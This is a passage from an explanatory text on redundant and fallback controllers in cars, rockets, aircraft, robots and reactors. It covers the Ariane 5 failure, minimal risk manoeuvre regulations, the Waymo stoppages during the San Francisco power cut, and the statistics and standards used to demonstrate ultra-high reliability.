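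The energy-like quantity from the Simplex proofs makes this precise. Each controller has its own such quantity, which falls at a rate λ while that controller is in charge. After τ seconds it has shrunk by a factor of e^(−λτ). In the same state, however, one controller's quantity may be up to μ times as large as the other's. Each stay of τ seconds followed by a switch can therefore multiply the quantity by as much as

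μe^(−λτ).

This factor is below 1, so that the disturbance dies out, if

τ > ln μ / λ.

If each quantity halves every second and μ is 3, the minimum stay is about 1.6 seconds. If the system switched every second instead, the quantity could grow by half at each switch and reach about 58 times its original size after ten switches. This growth may not happen, because the formula covers the worst case, but keeping to the minimum stay rules it out.

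A minimum stay also adds risk, because the channel in control may itself go wrong before the stay ends. The Safety Shell therefore applies its two-second wait only before returning to a preferred channel, not when danger is close.

Jäger and colleagues use no fixed waiting time. Their system hands control back to the advanced controller only when the quantity has fallen well below the boundary of the safe region, so small fluctuations near the boundary cannot make it switch back and forth. While a backup is in charge, the system switches to another only if that one recovers faster, which limits the number of switches. They argue that a waiting time is unnecessary near the path because a single quantity can be used to prove that the robot remains stable under any sequence of switches there. Nobody can show that such a quantity falls while a neural network is in control, so the monitor still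 has to intervene if the network leads the robot out of the safe region again.

### When the standby has already failed

The European rocket Ariane 5 had a running standby that could take over within a fraction of a second. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the standby failed before the active unit did, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, one active and one on hot standby, which used identical hardware and software to calculate its orientation and speed. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both units failed to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight, and had not protected this conversion against a larger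 value. The calculation was useful only before lift-off, but the software kept running it for about 40 seconds afterwards.

The standby unit failed first and shut itself down. The active unit failed in the same way in the next data cycle, at most 72 milliseconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

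Neither unit was broken. The design specification required a unit to shut down after any software error, on the assumption that such errors came from random hardware faults, which would not occur in both units at once. The board concluded that the units could have continued to send their best estimates instead. Restarting them was impractical because a unit cannot easily recalculate the rocket's orientation after a shutdown. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the remedies, which included ending these shutdowns and reviewing how the rocket handles double failures.

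Copies of a learned controller normally fail in the same way, which was a rare accident for the Ariane units. A hot copy receives the same images as the active one, so it has usually produced the same bad plan by the time a monitor rejects the first. A cold copy starts up in the same scene and will probably misread it too. Unlike the Ariane units, which reported that they had failed, a learned copy sends out a plan that looks normal, so the switch goes ahead and the monitor has to detect and confirm the same mistake again. In the example above, this takes another 0.4 seconds and 8 metres.

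Using a different network as the standby helps only as far as it fails on different scenes, however fast the switch is.

Engineers can test a standby in the conditions it will meet. The Ariane project left the new rocket's flight path out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units on that path. The board found that a ground test with simulated sensor signals would have exposed the fault. A carmaker that brings its software to a new city or to motorways can run the standby on recordings from there, but the recordings will include only the kinds of scene it has thought to record.

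### Machines that cannot simply stop

A takeover also needs a destination. How long the standby has to work depends on how far the machine is from a safe state.

| Machine | Safe state | What has to keep working until then |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Standing still, away from traffic | Perception, steering and brakes, for seconds |
| Airliner | Standing on a runway | Flight controls, for minutes or hours |
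| Walking robot | Sitting or lying down | Balance control and motor power, for a second or more |
| Nuclear reactor | Shut down and cool | Cooling, for days or longer |

An airliner over an ocean may be three hours from the nearest suitable airport, so a standby may have to fly it for that long. The A340-600 therefore carries several flight control computers, any one of which can control the aircraft.

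Cutting the power stops many industrial robots safely, because brakes hold their arms in place. A two-legged robot falls instead, and may land on the person who pressed the emergency button. The standby also has little time to take over. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its feet and 2 centimetres off balance, the offset grows to about 7 centimetres in 0.6 seconds and 20 centimetres in 0.9 seconds if nothing corrects it. By then the robot usually has to take a step to stay upright. The standby therefore has to control the robot until it reaches a safe state, for example by making it crouch until it can rest on the ground.

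A reactor can shut down without electricity, since its control rods drop into the core when the magnets that hold them release. But radioactive decay continues to produce heat, about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown. A day later it is still about half a per cent, or 15 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. The shutdown channel can be simple and act once, but the cooling system has to remain fail-operational long after shutdown.

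A car has the easiest task of the four, but its standby still needs to perceive the road. Drago and colleagues assumed that a stored emergency stop, which brakes without perceiving anything, succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

### Rules for minimal risk manoeuvres

UN Regulation 157 contains the most specific rules for cars. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver may look away. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes. When the system can no longer continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the signal unless the system or the car has failed severely. The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².

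These numbers determine how long a standby has to drive. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres during the 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the main channel fails as the request begins, the standby may have to drive for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre, staying in its lane among other vehicles. The exception for severe failures allows a weaker standby to stop sooner, but the driver then gets less warning, and the car may come to rest in a live lane.

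The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles. It also aims for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², and requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. The vehicle may move again only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise, and requires them to stop the car if the driver ignores repeated warnings.

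A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems could not bind manufacturers in 2026. A UN working party approved a draft in January, and the forum responsible for UN vehicle rules planned to vote on it in June. Such regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries. The draft relies less on fixed figures than Regulation 157 does. Under it, manufacturers would justify their designs, including the fallback, in a documented safety case.

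### Hundreds of cars stopping at once

These rules deal with one car at a time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped all over the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm before proceeding. On one day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

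Confirmation, which took 0.3 seconds in the car example, therefore depended on remote operators shared by all the cars. A team that is large enough when cars need help independently can be far too small when one cause affects them all. Waymo has about 70 remote operators on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 operators can answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes.

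Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages to California's regulator (World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*), each lasting at least two minutes (Wang 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, records at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

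The mobile network also failed in places, and CBS News reports that cars lost contact with the company. Most of them pulled over and parked, as a minimal risk manoeuvre should ensure. At the hearing, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators had caused the problem by requiring one. This may explain some of the stoppages, but Waymo attributes them to the backlog, not lost connections.

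The stopped cars also obstructed one another. One car that waits at a junction for two minutes is a nuisance, but several can close the junction. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that operators may have to free some cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's remedy was to alert its cars to regional power cuts so that they proceed more decisively at dark junctions. This reduces the operators' workload by leaving more of the decision to the learned driver. The company also paused its service that evening and instructed the fleet to pull over and return to its depots in waves. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) puts the pause at 6 pm, 14 minutes after the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine.

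In the Cyprus Mail article *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules guaranteeing backup remote operators in a catastrophic failure. More operators would shorten the queue for remote help, but they would not help a car that has lost its connection, which needs an onboard standby that can find a place to park.

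Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

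## How much reliability can be demonstrated

Before a redundant learned controller enters service, the company deploying it and the authority approving it need evidence of how rarely it fails. The most direct evidence comes from running the controller many times and counting the failures. For a very reliable system, this takes too many runs to be practical, so engineers look for ways to gain the same confidence from fewer.

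### What a clean test proves

Suppose a controller handles n test scenes without a failure. If its true failure probability is p and the scenes are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5 per cent when np reaches 3. After n clean scenes, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below

3/n.

If a controller completes 1,000 test scenes without a failure, the test shows with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 3 scenes out of 1,000, however good it really is. One failure during the test raises that limit to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To demonstrate the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day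 and night more than 340 years. These limits hold only if the test scenes occur in the same proportions as in service and nobody changes the controller afterwards.

Two papers from 1993 drew general conclusions from this arithmetic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail in one 10-hour mission out of a billion. Testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. In data from six programs whose failure rates fell as developers removed bugs, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

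They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input. If a program has to respond once a month and each response takes only a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time drops to 16 days. A reactor's shutdown channel, which seldom has to act, is closer to this case than a car's driving software, which acts many times a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics. In this approach, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. An assessor who begins with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about 1 chance in 1,000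 of surviving another million. To expect a million hours without a failure after testing for a thousand, the assessor must expect almost that many before the test.

A developer's good record is also weak support for such a belief. If a company's methods have produced n systems that all met their target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, it is 90 per cent. Both papers claim only that nobody could establish this level of reliability before the systems had been in use for a very long time, not that nobody can build such systems.

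In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected the common reading that their earlier work had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the uncertainty to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right. That program is a serious weakness when testing a learned driving system, because in many scenes nobody has specified the right answer.

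### Why redundancy does not avoid the testing

Engineers can get round these limits by testing redundant channels separately and multiplying their failure probabilities, but only if the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail in 1 execution out of a million and run once a second, with a vote on their outputs. If the programs fail independently, the vote fails about once in 90 million hours. Without that assumption, the same failure rates allow anything from no failures of the vote to a failure in about 1 hour out of 100.

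The range is so wide because the probability that two particular programs fail together is added to the vote's failure probability without being multiplied by anything small. Each pair's probability of failing together must therefore meet the target for the whole system, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

A long test can also give false reassurance. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, they would calculate a rate of 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. Experiments can therefore refute independence when joint failures are frequent, but cannot confirm it at the rates that life-critical systems need.

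### BMW's thousand pedestrians

Werling and colleagues give a small example of how much independence between sensors helps. A car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively.

A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still miss the next pedestrian. The example therefore estimates each failure probability as

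(misses + 1)/(encounters + 2),

which is the average an assessor obtains after starting with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The three estimates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The three products are 2, 3 and 6 in a million and the last term is negligible, so the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 clean encounters to give the same estimate, a hundred times as many. These figures are best estimates, not safe limits. If each sensor were at its 95 per cent limit (3, 4.7 and 6.3 in 1,000), the vote would fail about 6 times in 100,000, though all three are unlikely to be that bad at once.

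The hundredfold saving comes entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, the vote worked in all 1,000 encounters, and the same formula applied to the vote itself gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,002. Both calculations use the same encounters, and they differ only because one multiplies the sensors' separate results.

If the sensors fail independently, the third should miss only about 1 in 330 of the pedestrians that the second misses. If it missed 1 in 10 of them instead, those two sensors would fail together twice in 10,000 encounters, 18 times the figure calculated for the whole vote. The test can't distinguish the two cases, because the second sensor missed only one pedestrian. By the 3/n rule, confirming 1 in 330 would take about 1,000 misses by the second sensor, none of them shared by the third. At 2 misses per 1,000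 encounters, engineers would need 500,000 encounters to collect them, five times as many as the independence assumption was meant to avoid.

BMW accepts this risk because testing directly is impractical. In the example of the partly blocked lane, the car encounters the scene once in 50 hours, and one collision in ten would cause a severe injury. To keep such injuries to one in a billion hours, the car must fail to react in no more than 1 in 2 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million clean trials. With three equally good, independent sensors, about 2,450 clean trials of each would be enough. The numbers are illustrative, but assuming independence saves more testing as the target becomes stricter.

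### Looking for what the sensors share

In its dependent-performance analysis, BMW looks for conditions that could weaken several sensors at once, rather than assuming that the sensors are independent. Radar and lidar, for instance, both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. The engineers therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for scenes with a stationary object instead of averaging over all scenes.

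To find such factors, specialists first list everything that might affect a sensor, such as rain, the car's speed or the angle of the vehicle ahead. They then vary these factors on a test track. Werling and colleagues use artificial data to show why the factors should vary together. In their example, changing one of four factors at a time revealed two influences in 100 experiments. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 experiments and also revealed a third influence, the angle, whose effect depended on speed. A factor with a weak effect stays in the model if it affects more than one sensor, because it can still make them fail together.

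Accounting for a shared factor can change the answer greatly. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians appeared in heavy rain and all three misses happened there. The sensors' estimated miss rates in rain become 1, 2 and 3 in 102, and the vote fails in about 1 in 1,000 rainy encounters. Over all encounters it fails about 1.1 times in 10,000, ten times as often as before. Part of the increase comes from having only 100 rainy encounters, too few to test even the sensor with no misses well.

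The engineers then link all the factors, sensors and consequences in a network of probabilities and simulate the scene many times. In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulations gave an injury rate about ten times the maximum allowed for the entire system. The main cause was speed, because a faster car needs more room to brake and all three sensors detected the obstacle later. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

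Engineers can measure the factors they have listed, but the model omits any they did not list. After accounting for the known factors, they treat the remaining outright misses as independent. They support this assumption by using different sensor types and training the three networks on separate data sets. Separate data sets should reduce shared misses, but using the same labelling rules could still leave all three networks with the same gap. Werling and colleagues mention the β model of shared failures as an alternative, but note that failures are too rare to estimate its parameters well.

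### Combining a test with earlier evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system's reliability beforehand, from how it was developed, what the analysis found and how an earlier version performed. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires them to express this knowledge as a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and few people could defend the details of one. Researchers at City, University of London have developed conservative Bayesian methods, which require only one or two statements about the failure rate and use the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them.

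Suppose that before the test the assessors are confident to a degree θ that the failure probability is at most ε. They want to show that it is at most p, a less demanding figure. In the worst case, a good system fails with probability exactly ε and a bad one with a probability only just above p, because a clean test then does least to tell them apart. After n clean scenes, their confidence is at least

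θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

For example, let ε be 1 in 100,000 and p 1 in 10,000. Assessors who were 90 per cent confident before the test that the system meets ε need about 8,300 clean scenes to become 95 per cent confident that it meets p. The 3/n rule requires 30,000. If they were only 50 per cent confident, they need about 33,000, so the earlier evidence does not shorten the test. Good prior evidence can reduce the number of scenes needed severalfold, but not by several powers of ten.

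A different prior statement suits the possibly perfect channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. If assessors give a simple monitor a probability θ of having no faults, then after n clean demands the chance that it fails on the next is at most

(1 − θ)/(θen),

where e is 2.718. With θ at 0.9 and 1,000 clean demands, this is about 1 in 24,000, compared with 1 in 1,002 from BMW's formula. Nobody can claim this advantage for a large neural network, which almost certainly mishandles some scene.

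A single failure during the test reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero unless the assessors have stated how low the failure rate could plausibly be. If they said only that the rate is probably below ε, the worst case includes the possibility that every system below ε is perfect, and the failure rules that out. For two learned channels, the most useful prior statement would be about how rarely the second repeats the first one's mistakes. The experiments with detectors and handwritten digits give little support for a strong statement of this kind, because overlaps of nearly half were common.

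### What a long driving record can show

A large fleet can show that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers, because the human injury rate is a much weaker target than aviation's. Waymo's figures for 271 million driverless miles imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. With 3 observed crashes, the true rate is at most about one in 35 million miles at 95 per cent confidence, compared with one in 4.7 million for human drivers. The conclusion still depends on whether Waymo estimated the human figure fairly, but the fleet has driven far enough to show a difference of this size.

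The same record is weak evidence about rare shared failures. If some combination of errors caused a serious crash once in 500 million miles, there would be a 58 per cent chance that no such crash had happened yet. Counting miles also exaggerates the evidence when failures cluster, as they did on the days when many Waymo cars met the same roadworks. The strength of the evidence about closed lanes depends on how many different closures the cars have met. If they had handled 300 correctly, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the probability of failure per closure, however many miles they had driven.

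Crash totals also omit the scenes in which one channel failed and another prevented the harm. These scenes are far more common than crashes, and they would show how much the second channel contributes. An operator could count them by recording what each channel would have done throughout every drive, but would still need a way to find the errors that all the channels made together.

A fleet has driven most of its miles on software it no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage, so only long operation after the repair restores full confidence. Waymo replaced the release that covered the school-bus failures about eleven weeks later. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a release lasts six weeks, 24 million miles without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the release fails less than once in 8 million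 miles.

Miles driven by earlier releases can still count as prior evidence. Suppose the old release had a failure rate of at most one per 90 million miles, and assessors are 90 per cent confident that the new one is as good. The conservative formula then requires about 8.4 million failure-free miles, instead of 30 million, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new release fails at most once in 10 million miles. But the assessors must justify the 90 per cent separately. If 29 out of 30 earlier releases had caused no new serious problem, the successes-and-trials formula would give a 94 per cent probability that the next one will cause none either.

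Developers can test a new release on recorded data. BMW records the sensor inputs from its track experiments and runs each new version of the software on them instead of repeating the experiments. This works for testing perception, since the new software does not change what the sensors recorded, but not for testing driving decisions, because a recording cannot show how traffic would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. Waymo uses simulated traffic that does react, and says that its Critic reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Thirty billion simulated miles without a failure would put the failure rate below one per 10 billion miles, but only on roads that behave like the simulated ones.

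BMW also watches for problems that its analysis missed. A team working around the clock examines every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, and BMW switches the system off on stretches of road where incidents unexpectedly cluster. This monitoring limits how long a shared failure can continue, but it does not help the first cars affected.

### What standards and regulators give credit for

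Under ISO 26262, two elements built to ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each meets the requirement alone. BMW's sensor channels do not meet it individually. Werling and colleagues trace this problem to the standard's premise that developers can correct every error they find. No current perception system will detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, and more testing will always uncover further misses.

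A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies. It suggests dividing a numerical risk target for the whole vehicle among its components. This would allow redundancy to be credited as probabilities, but Werling and colleagues find the standard vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in vehicles, shifts the focus from the program to the training data and tools. It assumes that the AI component has already been given its part of the target, so it does not determine how much of the target two learned channels may share. It also recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

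BMW obtained approval for its Level 3 system with a safety framework that counted redundancy only when calculating risk. The company built every channel to the full grade and used probabilities, along with the dependence analysis, to show that voting among the channels misses few enough obstacles.

Standards outside the car industry are also cautious about numerical reliability claims for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest integrity level, but recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate very low failure rates. That level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take 300 million hours without such a failure to show. By contrast, the aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini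 quoted prescribed development practices and set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no method of estimating them deserved enough confidence. In their view, such practices fall far short of showing that software meets a very low failure rate.

Aviation authorities emphasise a separate monitor for learned components. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) summarise guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap and a joint process standard that SAE and EUROCAE are still developing. They read all three as placing the learned component under an independently designed monitor, hard constraints and human supervision. They work for a company that builds such systems, so they have an interest in that reading. They caution that these documents differ in legal status and do not form one certification system.

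Nuclear regulators give the clearest credit for channels of different design and the least for software alone. Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has asked applicants to consider a shared software fault that disables a digital protection system, and to show that the plant could cope or that a different system could perform the same function. Since 2023 it has also considered risk-based arguments for other measures. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The protection system at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Under that limit, software alone could not have met the target, so the hard-wired channel had to provide the remaining reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the requirement for a newer British reactor design was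 a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

Grosvenor and colleagues add that the US commission, in its 2024 assessment of AI, expects physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety. The commission lists unfamiliar inputs and having no way to know the right answer among the weaknesses of learned models. Adding a second neural network would not by itself overcome either weakness.

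The credit a second learned channel earns depends on the industry. A carmaker that analyses the dependence between the channels can use the second one to lower the calculated risk, but not the development grade. An aircraft maker that follows the pattern Grosvenor and colleagues describe would still need an independent monitor, and in their view a learned judge that shares the first model's blind spots cannot fill that role. In a British reactor, a second software channel would be subject to the limit on software, but a hard-wired one would not.

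Werling and colleagues want ISO 26262 revised to tie its integrity levels to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does. Developers could then calculate how software faults and missed detections interact, and justify a lower integrity level for channels that are imperfect but different enough. The industry would first have to agree on which assumptions about dependence to allow in such calculations.
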